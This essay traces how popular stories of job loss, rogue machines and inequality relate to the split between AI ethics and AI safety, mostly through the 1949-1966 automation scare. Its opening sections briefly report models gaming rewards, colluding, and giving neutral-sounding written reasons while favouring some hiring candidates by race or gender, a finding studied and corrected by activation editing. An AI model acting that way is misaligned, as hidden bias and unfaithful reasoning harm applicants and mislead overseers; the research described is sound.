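# How Popular Stories of Robot Threat Shaped the Split Between AI Ethics and AI Safety

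## Two research communities and three stories about dangerous machines

Two research and advocacy communities study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics focuses mainly on bias, lack of accountability, poor labour conditions and other harms of AI systems in use. AI safety focuses mainly on AI systems that behave in unintended or uncontrollable ways, with possible consequences up to human extinction. Both communities took shape in the 2010s, and by 2023 many of their members were arguing in public over which dangers deserved attention and money.

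The public had been hearing about dangerous machines for much longer. Since about 1950, the press, films, politicians and hobby forums have circulated three main stories: machines take the jobs, machines escape control, and machines deepen inequality. These stories may have helped to split the two communities, but there are serious rival explanations. The communities also differ in academic training, funders and moral outlook, and those differences might have produced the same quarrel even if the stories had never circulated.

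### What each community studies

AI ethics draws on philosophy, critical theory and the sociology of technology as well as computer science. It gained momentum when AI systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). Researchers typically ask whom a system harms, who is accountable, and how people can contest wrong decisions. The field's two main conferences, both dating from 2018, are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Independent institutes such as the Distributed AI Research Institute do similar work outside universities.

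AI safety began with a worry about machines that did not yet exist. Bo and colleagues trace its ideas to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Both treated machines more capable than humans as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into five engineering problems. These were how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects, how to stop it from gaming the reward used to train it, how to supervise work that is hard to check, how to let a system explore without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable when conditions differ from its training.

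AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts from AI companies, non-profits and individuals. To sample the field for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to add papers from 35 labs and individual researchers to an existing collection. The newer International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference that people from both communities attend.

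Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Some subjects appeared almost only in AI ethics: facial recognition, software that manages workers, data collection without consent, and the lack of any appeal against an automated decision. Others appeared almost only in AI safety, including AI systems that improve themselves, systems that collude with one another, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. The fields also share many concerns, including weak regulation, unreliable benchmarks, and the difficulty of knowing why a model did what it did. AI ethics researchers tend to ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision, while safety researchers tend to ask whether it helps someone monitor and control the system. Roytburg and Miller summarize the contrast as one between justice and control.

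### One hiring system, two sets of questions

Take a company that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read job applications and decide whom to interview.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked whether language models treat groups of applicants differently, which is probably the first question an AI ethics researcher would ask. They created pairs of fictitious candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen models then answered yes or no to each candidate for real US job postings. Over 24,024 pairs, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to the White-named candidate 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names by at most 3.01 points, though the evidence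 is weak for two of them, and four showed no clear gap.

The ethics questions also extend to law and responsibility. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City already requires bias audits of such tools.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from a suspicion more typical of AI safety, that a model which behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. Earlier researchers had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed a model's bias. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions but made the hiring task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only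 the top 10% of candidates. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias and gave neutral-sounding grounds for each decision.

To fix this, they edited the model's internals. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers a network computes while producing an answer) over inputs about each group, and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race or gender. While the model judged applications, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. A safety researcher would see the race gap as one instance of a general failure, in which a system does what its instructions forbid and nobody can tell from its stated reasons. The race gap also gives some reason to wonder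 whether the small gaps that Gao and colleagues measured with fairly sparse prompts would stay small inside a real company.

Neither team fits neatly on its side of the example. Gao and colleagues are finance scholars. Marks works at Anthropic, an AI company with a large safety programme, but the paper is about discrimination, a classic AI ethics subject. Such cases are common. When Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, they classed 51% of those with two or more papers as mixed, although a single keyword from the other side was enough to qualify. Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 researchers in their survey by discipline instead of by camp: 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical (people who study a technology together with its users and institutions), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy.

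Many people with strong views on AI belong to neither community. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list security professionals, open-source developers, investors and libertarians among others. They also point out that the names are loaded. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it misjudges. Calling only one side "ethics" overlooks that concern for distant generations is also a moral position. "Alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, is even harder to place, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats it sometimes as a third camp and sometimes as part of either community.

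### Three stories, three culprits

In the job-loss story, machines leave large numbers of people without paid work. In the rogue-machine story, machines act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. In the inequality story, machines enrich or empower some people at the expense of others, including through discrimination.

Each story also frames an issue, making one cause, one victim and one remedy stand out. In the standard account among communication researchers, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment and a remedy by making some facts prominent and leaving others out. Entman's example was American news during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy. *Narrative Media Framing in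 Political Discourse* (2025) describes the kind of framing most relevant here, in which a writer condenses a complicated issue into a simple story.

| Story | Cause | Victim | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Machines that work more cheaply than people | Workers, and those who depend on their wages | Retraining, income support, slower adoption |
| Rogue machine | A machine whose goals its makers stated badly or can no longer change | Everyone | Better technical control, or a decision not to build it |
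| Inequality | The people and firms that design, own and use the machine | Groups with little power to begin with | Audits, legal rights, regulation, shared ownership |

The hiring system fits all three stories. In the job-loss story, it harms the recruiters whose work it now does. In the inequality story, it harms the applicants it wrongly turns away. In the rogue-machine story, it doesn't follow its instructions. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the others. A screening system that followed its instructions perfectly could still put recruiters out of work, and could still discriminate if its owner wanted it to.

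The stories are less uniform than they look in the table. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities (2026)* applied Entman's scheme to writing about one version of the inequality story and found five kinds of remedy, including both expanding access to generative AI and resisting it. Three is also not the only possible count. One scheme described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) sorts AI news into existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balanced view of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the case for building AI faster. That scheme has no separate category for job loss, which would be a strange omission in a history that starts in 1950.

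People who disagree about the cause and the victim can still agree about the remedy. This allows them to form a policy coalition, in which groups act together on a law or policy whether or not they share reasons for doing so. Bristow and colleagues note that the two AI communities support many of the same policy proposals.

### What "lay" means

A lay narrative is a story about machines that circulates among non-specialists through the press, fiction, politics and hobby forums. Anyone can have told it first, including specialists such as Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

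In February 1964 Wiener gave *U.S. News & World Report* an interview, published as "Machines Smarter Than Men?" Asked whether future machines would take many more jobs from humans, he answered, "They will." He said that thinking robots taking over the earth were science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine. He added that a computer with a badly chosen criterion for victory could technically win a war while destroying everything. The three-page interview gave readers both the job-loss story and the rogue-machine story from a highly qualified source.

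Wiener also mixed expert argument with popular stories when he wrote for scientists. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) told readers to reject the complacency of "the man in the street", who believed that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control. He argued against this belief first with checkers programs that had learned to beat their programmer, and then with fairy tales about a sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop the broom and a monkey's paw that grants wishes in the most literal and horrible way. A scientist was using popular stories to correct a popular opinion, and magazines then carried his warnings back to the public. A "lay" story is therefore one that circulates among the public, whatever the expertise of the person telling it.

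### Four ways a story can affect a research field

A popular story can act on researchers in at least four ways, and they do not all push in the same direction.

- It can recruit people. Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies to hire, because it makes the work sound important.
- It can be something to define oneself against. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite an AI ethics paper from 2022 which argued that fears of losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack.
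- Another profession can take it over and then own the question. Gao and colleagues took their test of hiring models from labour economists, who had been sending out paired fictitious résumés for two decades.
- It can give unlike groups a common language. At a management dinner in New York in 1950, reported in Time's *Come the Revolution*, the head of a public administration institute discussed mass unemployment in terms of the "cybernetic revolution" that Wiener had predicted.

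When a field defines itself against a story, it is often doing what sociologists call boundary work, which means marking off its own subject as serious and a rival's as not. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, introduced the term for the ways scientists describe science to the public, and stressed the authority, careers, money and freedom from political interference they stand to gain. His main case was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who had to set science apart from both religion and practical engineering. Gieryn argued that the description of science changes with the rival, so that science can look empirical on one occasion and theoretical on another. In AI, researchers compete for the right to say who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put it. A rival is easier to dismiss when its subject is already familiar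 from popular films.

### What counts as evidence of influence

The best evidence that a story shaped a field is a founder's statement that it was a reason for entering the field or choosing a problem. Preferably, the statement was made at the time and not in a memoir thirty years later. Explicit rejection also counts, because a researcher who tells reporters to stop printing pictures of killer robots has plainly been influenced by the story, even while reacting against it.

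Timing can rule out influence more easily than it can prove it. In 1949 the *New York Times* invited Wiener to write about the coming machine age. He rewrote the essay at the editor's request, but the paper never ran it. *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), a post on the archive site Monoskop, recounts how an independent scholar found the draft, *The Machine Age* (1949), in a university archive in December 2012. The essay therefore did not reach the public of the 1950s, though its ideas may well have, since Wiener was giving similar warnings in speeches.

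Experiments that measure changes in opinion provide another kind of evidence. Entman cites one by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% when they described the same programme as letting 400 die. This shows that wording can strongly affect people's choices when they have little other information, but not that a particular story influenced a particular audience. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced readers. An effect on survey respondents also does not establish a similar effect on the people who start research institutes.

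Resemblance alone does not show that one text influenced another. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much early AI safety discussion took place, remarks on how closely Wiener's 1960 article matches the forum's own themes. The match is real, but the post treats it as a discovery, which if anything hints that the forum's members had not been working from Wiener. Two writers who both know the story of the sorcerer's apprentice will sound alike even if neither has read the other. The same caution applies to general claims that fiction shapes technology. The World Economic Forum's 2018 essay *Are we expecting automation to give us modern day slaves?* follows the image of the robot slave from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films and on to digital assistants. It asserts that such stories influence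 what engineers set out to build, but names no engineer who was influenced.

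## Job loss: the automation scare of 1949 to 1966

On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), Wiener explained why he had refused a large company's recent request for advice on whether to start making automatic control equipment.

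The idea was to feed a small, cheap, fast computer readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and have it turn shafts that drove other machinery. Sensors would send the shafts' positions back to the computer so that it could correct its errors. New instructions would let the same equipment do a different job. Wiener expected this to lead to factories without employees, including automatic car assembly lines, and to a critical situation within ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the army and industry rushed to replace them with machines, mass unemployment could come within two years.

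Wiener suggested that the union might make such machines itself and secure the profits for an organisation that served labour, or suppress the idea completely. He promised to support either policy, but warned that other people would soon think of the same machines. He also wrote that workers who compete with slaves, whether human or mechanical, must accept the working conditions of slaves. The machines in this letter do exactly what their owners want. Wiener thought the unemployment would be disastrous because of who those owners were, so his version of the job-loss story was already partly about inequality.

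### Frankenstein and the payroll clerks

Wiener repeated the warning at the New York management dinner that Time reported in 1950. Another speaker, a vice president of the computer maker Remington Rand, said his company's UNIVAC could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He did not say how many clerks it would replace, but he was confident that the company had not created a "Frankenstein" that could turn on its makers and wreck society. Time used the monster as a subheading. Wiener also worried about machines escaping control, but he spoke that evening about jobs, and it was the executive who brought up the monster. Time's readers therefore met the warning about mass unemployment alongside a horror story, and those who found the monster silly had some excuse for dismissing the warning too.

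Luther Gulick, the head of the public administration institute, made the dinner's most precise forecast. He said that the new machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 workers, and 16.5% of office staff. Those percentages describe what machines could do, without saying when, but he also gave a checkable estimate that they would replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years.

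Civilian employment in the United States was about 59 million in 1950 and about 66 million in 1960. It fell in only two years of the decade, the recession years of 1954 and 1958, according to the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). In early 1961, during another recession, 5.4 million Americans were out of work for any reason. Machines could still have replaced 7.5 million people, since many could have found other jobs. The commission did count 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs in factories than at the end of the Korean War in 1953, even after two good years. But that net loss is less than a tenth of Gulick's number, and the population "without support or function" that he feared did not appear.

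Kurt Vonnegut, who had worked in public relations at General Electric, soon took up the story in his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952). It describes an America in which engineers and managers run automatic factories, while most other people must choose between the army and a public works corps. They have enough to eat but nothing useful to do. They eventually revolt and smash the machines, but some of them soon start repairing one for fun. The machines themselves never rebel. One character credits Wiener by name with the idea that a second industrial revolution would devalue routine mental work, which makes the book an unusually clear case of a novelist taking a story from a scientist.

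### Congress takes up automation

In October 1955 a subcommittee of Congress held nine days of hearings on automation, a word that was not yet in standard dictionaries. Reuther, by then president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, was the most worried of the prominent witnesses. Time's *Automation* reported that he described an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117, and that he predicted electronic controls would run entire plants and offices. He wanted the government to start planning before the country drifted into mass unemployment.

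In *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), the subcommittee's report to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, the members were pleased to note that "not a single witness" had opposed automation. Union leaders wanted retraining, severance pay and help with moving, and the members agreed that companies should count such costs against their savings from new machines. They proposed no major economic law and mainly recommended keeping the economy prosperous, so that people who lost one job could easily find another. They were most disturbed by a shortage of scientists and technicians, since the Soviet Union was graduating engineers at nearly twice the American rate.

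The report is dated 25 November 1955, though *Automation Now and Then* (Bassett and Roberts, 2019), a history of automation anxiety, places it in 1956. The history also describes how John Diebold, the consultant who had popularised the word "automation", tried to keep robots out of the discussion. He objected to people who treated the subject as "a mystical pseudoscience of robots and giant brains". He had reason to worry. In June 1955 the British magazine *Punch* had printed a cartoon that depicted the threat of unemployment as a giant robot. The robot, labelled "Automation", stood at the gates of a factory advertising for hands, while a worker with a spanner cowered in a shed.

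The subcommittee's members admitted that their calm depended on a strong economy. They wrote that any serious recession could magnify the problem. If automation reduced job opportunities for new workers, who numbered more than 750,000 a year, everyone would have to reconsider.

### The silent conquest

A recession began in April 1960, and unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes a February 1961 Time article, "The Automation Jobless", in which a business researcher ranked automation as the nation's second most important problem, after peace. In the May 1961 speech now famous for proposing a Moon landing, President Kennedy also asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete.

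The social scientist Donald Michael gave the fear a new name in his pamphlet *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, published in 1962 by the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California. He used "cybernation" to mean automation joined to computers. As Bassett and Roberts summarise it, Michael thought this combination differed in kind from earlier machinery. He expected it to cause mass unemployment, with the heaviest losses among groups that were already badly off, followed by unrest. Work would become a luxury, and people without it would have long lives to fill with leisure, which he doubted even a college education would prepare them to do. Yet he also thought a democracy needed cybernation to survive and that a moratorium on it was impossible.

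The *New York Times* put the predicted job losses on its front page. *Cybernation*, a response in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, was even more alarmed. Electrical workers had just won a 25-hour week, to Kennedy's annoyance, and the writer thought the real question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all. It is harder to tell how far the worry reached beyond such readers. Bassett and Roberts think the technical debate stayed among people with a special interest, while its themes of work, leisure and power spread more widely. They also find that the fear of conquest by intelligent machines "lurked beneath" some of the discussion without being its main subject.

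### The Triple Revolution

On 22 March 1964 a group of activists, academics and writers sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that could no longer win wars, and the worldwide demand for human rights. *Dissent* credited the memorandum to W. H. Ferry, vice president of the organisation behind Michael's pamphlet; Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*; and the economist Robert Theobald.

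The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), as the group called itself, built its economic argument in five steps.

1. Computers joined to self-regulating machines can produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.
2. American society distributes the right to buy those goods mainly through jobs.
3. People who lose their jobs can therefore buy very little, the goods they want go unmade, and other workers lose their jobs in turn.
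4. Military and space spending hides the problem. It directly employs 6 to 8 million people and supports at least as many other jobs, but it may not last.
5. The main economic problem has therefore changed from producing enough to distributing what machines can produce.

The committee concluded that government should guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", whether or not they worked.

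The committee relied on both official figures and inference. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and the committee thought that the official count of 4 million missed another 4 million people who had given up looking. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had produced only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". These figures show a weak labour market but don't establish that computers had weakened it, and almost all of the later argument was about whether they had.

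The committee rejected some officials' suggestion to slow the machines down and called for the "planned expansion of cybernation". For the transition, it proposed 100,000 additional teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year in public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and new taxes to redistribute income. Unions would bargain for the unemployed as well as for their members. The government would use licensing to control the speed and direction of cybernation and so reduce hardship.

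Sources disagree about how many people signed. *To get the whole world out of bed*, a hostile commentary in the conservative journal *Modern Age*, refers to 32 signers, and Bassett and Roberts repeat that number. The printed pamphlet has 26 names under the letter to Johnson and 34 in a list at the end. David Bazelon appears under the letter but not in the list. Adding him makes 35, which is also the total in the online archive of Linus Pauling's papers.

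### An attempted coalition

Pauling, a chemist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, signed alongside the pacifist A. J. Muste and a retired general. Other signatories included Bayard Rustin, who had organised the 1963 March on Washington; Ralph Helstein of the packinghouse workers' union; leaders of Students for a Democratic Society; and the socialist Norman Thomas. These groups were beginning to form a policy coalition, since each had its own reason to want the same programme. Peace campaigners needed an answer to the objection that disarmament would destroy jobs, civil rights campaigners needed incomes for people whom employers would not hire, and the labour signatories wanted protection for workers displaced by machines.

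Race was central to the memorandum. The committee wrote that cybernation was driving Black workers out of the economy faster than anyone else, and reported unemployment of about 30% among Black teenagers and about 15% among all teenagers. Theobald developed the connection in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964), where he warned that organisations could make their machine systems more efficient by putting people out of work.

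James Boggs, a Black car worker from Detroit, had the most direct experience of the problem. In Bassett and Roberts's account of his position, unions had admitted Black workers late and grudgingly, so they had the least seniority and would lose their jobs first. Talk about the dignity of labour meant little to people the labour movement had kept out. Boggs therefore wanted full cybernation, with incomes separated from jobs, rather than a campaign to save jobs that his neighbours might never get.

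Part of this case is well supported. The federal commission, which rejected much of the memorandum, agreed that new farm machinery had pushed many Black families off the land. They had reached the cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could qualify for. In 1964 unemployment ranged by race from 4.6% to 9.8%. These figures don't separate the effect of machines from that of employers who refused to hire Black workers. Boggs's argument relied on both, with discrimination determining who was most likely to lose work and automation eliminating the jobs.

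The coalition had weaknesses from the start. The March on Washington had demanded jobs as well as freedom, and the committee was now telling civil rights campaigners that promises of jobs were a "cruel and dangerous hoax". Bassett and Roberts find a fear on the organised left that workers without jobs would lose the power to strike. Helstein was the only union president on the list, and Reuther was not on it. In a footnote, Boggs and Theobald dissented from the programme of public works and housing, which they thought better suited to an economy of scarcity than to one of abundance. To their left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the analysis but argued that capitalism could not resolve the paradox it described.

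Two weeks later, the White House sent a polite reply that pointed to the War on Poverty and to a commission on technological change that Johnson had already requested. The memorandum can't have caused that commission, because its signatories had mentioned the planned commission in their covering letter. They had more success with movements than with government. Civil rights volunteers taught the text in Mississippi, Martin Luther King Jr. used its three revolutions in his last Sunday sermon in March 1968, and Philip José Farmer built a 1967 science fiction story on the guaranteed income it proposed. Members of an online forum revived the memorandum in 2003.

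### Bell against Michael

In January 1965 *Look*, *Fortune* and the *New York Times* published cheerful articles about automation within a few days of one another, which *Dissent*'s "Notebook" called a counterattack. The most careful attack came that August, when the sociologist Daniel Bell published "The Bogey of Automation" in *The New York Review of Books*. Bell was already a member of the federal commission, so he wasn't a neutral reviewer of the evidence.

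He sorted the case for cybernation into three claims and disputed each. He argued that cybernation was not a radical break with earlier mechanisation. He considered the claim that technical change was accelerating unprovable and probably false. He agreed that unemployment was serious but argued that automation had not caused it.

Bell's main measure was productivity, or output per hour. If machines were rapidly replacing people, the remaining workers should have been producing much more per hour. Productivity in the private economy had grown faster since the war, by 3% a year instead of 2%. But the largest gains had come in farming, where underemployed people had left for factory jobs. In manufacturing, where one would expect automation, the rate was only 2.5%. Bell also cited a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees in agencies that had brought in computers. Over three years the computers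 had displaced 1,628 of them, and at most 2% of those, or about 33 people, had lost their jobs.

Bell attributed the unemployment to slow economic growth, which he blamed on the Eisenhower administration's tight policies. With 70 million workers and productivity rising 3% a year, he reasoned, the economy had to add about 2 million jobs a year just to offset the productivity gains, and more for the young people now looking for work. He also pointed out that the automation story had made odd allies of conservatives and radicals. Conservatives liked it because, if the unemployed merely lacked skills, there was no need for deficit spending, while radicals thought it seemed to prove that the whole system was failing.

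Michael replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in November. He objected that national averages hide the cases that matter, and quoted the Secretary of Labor's remark that a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer is comfortable on average. He argued that companies had needed ten years to learn how to use computers and still used them badly, so an effect too small to appear in crude statistics might be about to grow. He had written that cybernation would "disrupt" the labour market, and he used the word to include people who kept a job but found its content and status transformed. He also doubted that the United States could have full employment without a war.

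Bell's reply in The New York Review of Books was rude and mostly effective. He pointed out that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had enjoyed full employment for a decade without a war. He also argued that if nobody could predict how fast industries would adopt computers, as Michael insisted, then Michael could not predict it either. On averages, Bell had already cited the economist Robert Solow, who found that unemployment had not become more concentrated in particular regions or occupations between 1950 and 1960. That finding is evidence against the view that machines were leaving unskilled workers without jobs. But it provides little evidence about the years after 1960, and the committee had dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to that year.

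Bell ended his August essay by complaining that "the specters of automation can only distract us" from harder political and economic problems. He wanted public money for housing, transport, health and education, and thought that a country with so many unmet needs could hardly run out of work. Critics would later make a similar argument that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms. In 1965, though, the speculative danger was unemployment caused by computers, and the present harms were poor housing and schools. Nothing suggests that the later critics took the argument from Bell, since people who compete for public attention probably reinvent it often.

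### The commission's answer

The unions had meanwhile settled for managing the change. Bell described the usual bargain, in which an employer could bring in new machines but could cut jobs only as fast as workers retired or left. New York's newspaper publishers offered those terms in one dispute, but the printers' union demanded more than most unions did and held out for keeping the existing number of jobs permanently. A worker with a protected job had less reason than Boggs's neighbours to want a guaranteed income for people without jobs.

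The federal government turned to economists. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes an "automation panic" in the press and the public, with interest groups demanding action and the Johnson administration looking for authoritative guidance. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Bell, Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. Only two members, Solow and the chairman Howard Bowen, were economists, but the commission took its framing of the problem directly from economics.

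Its central reasoning fits in one line. Unemployment falls only if

*g > p + n − h*

where *g* is the growth of total output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force, and *h* the rate at which average working hours decline. For the coming years the commission expected *p* to be about 2.8% and *n* about 1.9%, while hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year. The economy would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year merely to stop unemployment from rising, and it had seldom managed more than 3.5% for long. Automation enters this formula only as part of *p*, where a computer counts no differently from a better fertiliser. The government can't easily change *p*, and the commission thought it would be disastrous to try. It can raise *g* by cutting taxes or spending more.

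The commission therefore concluded in February 1966 that technical change had sped up somewhat, but that there had been no sharp break and none was likely in the next decade. In one sample of 20 major innovations, the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. The commission blamed high unemployment after 1953 on "passive public policy". Its best-known phrase was "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It found that machines affected which workers lost their jobs, but that the number who stayed unemployed depended on demand.

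Falling unemployment seemed to be proving it right. The rate had been 5.1% when Congress passed the law and was 4.0% as the members finished writing. A large tax cut in 1964 had helped, and no one had slowed the adoption of computers. The fall counts heavily against the claim that cybernation had already made full employment impossible. It also counts against Commentary's *Automation and the State*, in which Ben Seligman, who signed the memorandum, had argued that growth was producing no jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

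Although the commission rejected the Ad Hoc Committee's explanation of unemployment, it proposed similar remedies. It recommended a floor under family incomes and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which families with incomes below a set minimum would receive payments instead of paying tax. It also recommended that the government employ people who could not otherwise find work, that public education be free for fourteen years, and that a national computer system match workers with vacancies. The income floor was narrower than the universal right to an income that the Ad Hoc Committee had demanded, since it was meant for families who could not support themselves.

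Reuther signed the report seventeen years after Wiener's letter. He and four other members added a comment that it lacked a "tone of urgency". They agreed that the problems of the next decade were economically solvable and thought the obstacles were political.

### What the verdict left open

Congress had asked only about the next ten years, and the commission said it had not tried to deal with the distant future. Its finding that there was no evidence of a sharp break so far does not rule out that machines could someday do most paid work, or that growth might then fail to create enough jobs. The fall in unemployment is also a less reliable test than it seems, because spending on the Vietnam War was rising. The commission expected the war to reduce unemployment further and warned the country not to become complacent as a result. Europe and Japan therefore provided good evidence on Michael's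 question that full employment was possible without war, while the United States provided weaker evidence.

In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found a deeper gap. The reviewer imagined a National Horse Commission in 1907. The number of working horses had been rising for as long as anyone could remember, their hours were falling, and they were eating better every year. The commission would have projected these trends and recommended keeping demand high enough to employ every horse. Then the car, the truck and the tractor arrived. Output per horse rose sharply as horses left the farms, and the reviewer argued that no amount of deficit spending could have saved their jobs.

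The fable is aimed at an assumption behind the formula. More spending creates work for people only if they can still do enough things better or more cheaply than machines. In 1966 they plainly could, and the reviewer did not claim otherwise. The reviewer was mainly concerned with how national income would be divided between wages and returns on capital, since a horse that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the last draught animal lost its job. The commission had not discussed this division, so Wiener's worry about who would own the machines was still unanswered. The racial gap that Boggs had described also remained.

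The word "cybernation" soon fell out of use, but the fear kept returning. Bassett and Roberts call automation anxiety cyclical, and argue that each wave revives older images and arguments and attaches them to new machines, often before the machines work. They deliberately leave aside whether the latest alarm is justified. At a 2017 briefing for Congress, the historian Amy Bix showed decades of cartoons in which robots take people's jobs, but the historians on her panel agreed that something about the current technology was new (Perspectives Daily, 2017). They were right not to treat the cartoons as a refutation of current fears, since a forecast that failed in 1960 because computers could do very little is poor evidence about computers that can do much more.

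The scare did reach AI researchers, and the best evidence is that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, publicly rejected it. Bell used Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, against Michael. Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. He expected computers to think, make decisions and solve problems in revolutionary ways, but he treated jobs as a question for economics and believed that people would still have them. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, employers will use them mostly for arithmetic, and the share of stenographers will rise. In *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, he mocked the "criers of alarm" by name, including Michael and the economist Robert Heilbroner.

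Something similar happened in AI safety half a century later. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a LessWrong post, came out of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The post judged Wiener's job forecast naive, relying on an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. If 30 units of labour make 10 hot dogs at two units each and 10 buns at one unit each, and automation halves the labour in a hot dog, the same workers can make 15 of each. In this example, higher productivity makes people richer and leaves nobody idle. The post is good evidence that at least some people in AI safety had accepted the economists' answer. The link to AI ethics is much weaker, because Boggs's argument about who loses first only resembles what AI ethics researchers would later write about automated decisions.

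Several commenters on the post defended Wiener. They argued that he had been writing about machines that could do anything a person of average ability could do, and that since nobody had yet built one, the employment statistics since 1950 were not a test of his prediction.

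## Rogue machines: from Wiener's warning to Hollywood

The first robots were cheap workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. His brother Josef suggested the word "robot", which comes from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes artificial people from a substitute for living tissue and sells them around the world. Its general manager, Domin, promises that they will make goods so cheap that nobody will have to work. When workers riot against the robots that have taken their jobs, governments give the robots guns to stop the riots and then send them to war, and the company keeps filling orders. Eventually the robots revolt and kill every human except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

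Čapek's *R.U.R.* combined job loss, the company's greed and the robots' revolt in a single plot. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), compiled a LessWrong timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk. His entry on the play describes robots that grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, but it leaves out the riots, the wages and the company. In the decades between the play and the timeline, the fear of losing control of machines had become separate from the fear of losing work to them.

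Isaac Asimov disliked stories about robots that destroy their makers, so he gave his robots three built-in laws. He first set them out in the short story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

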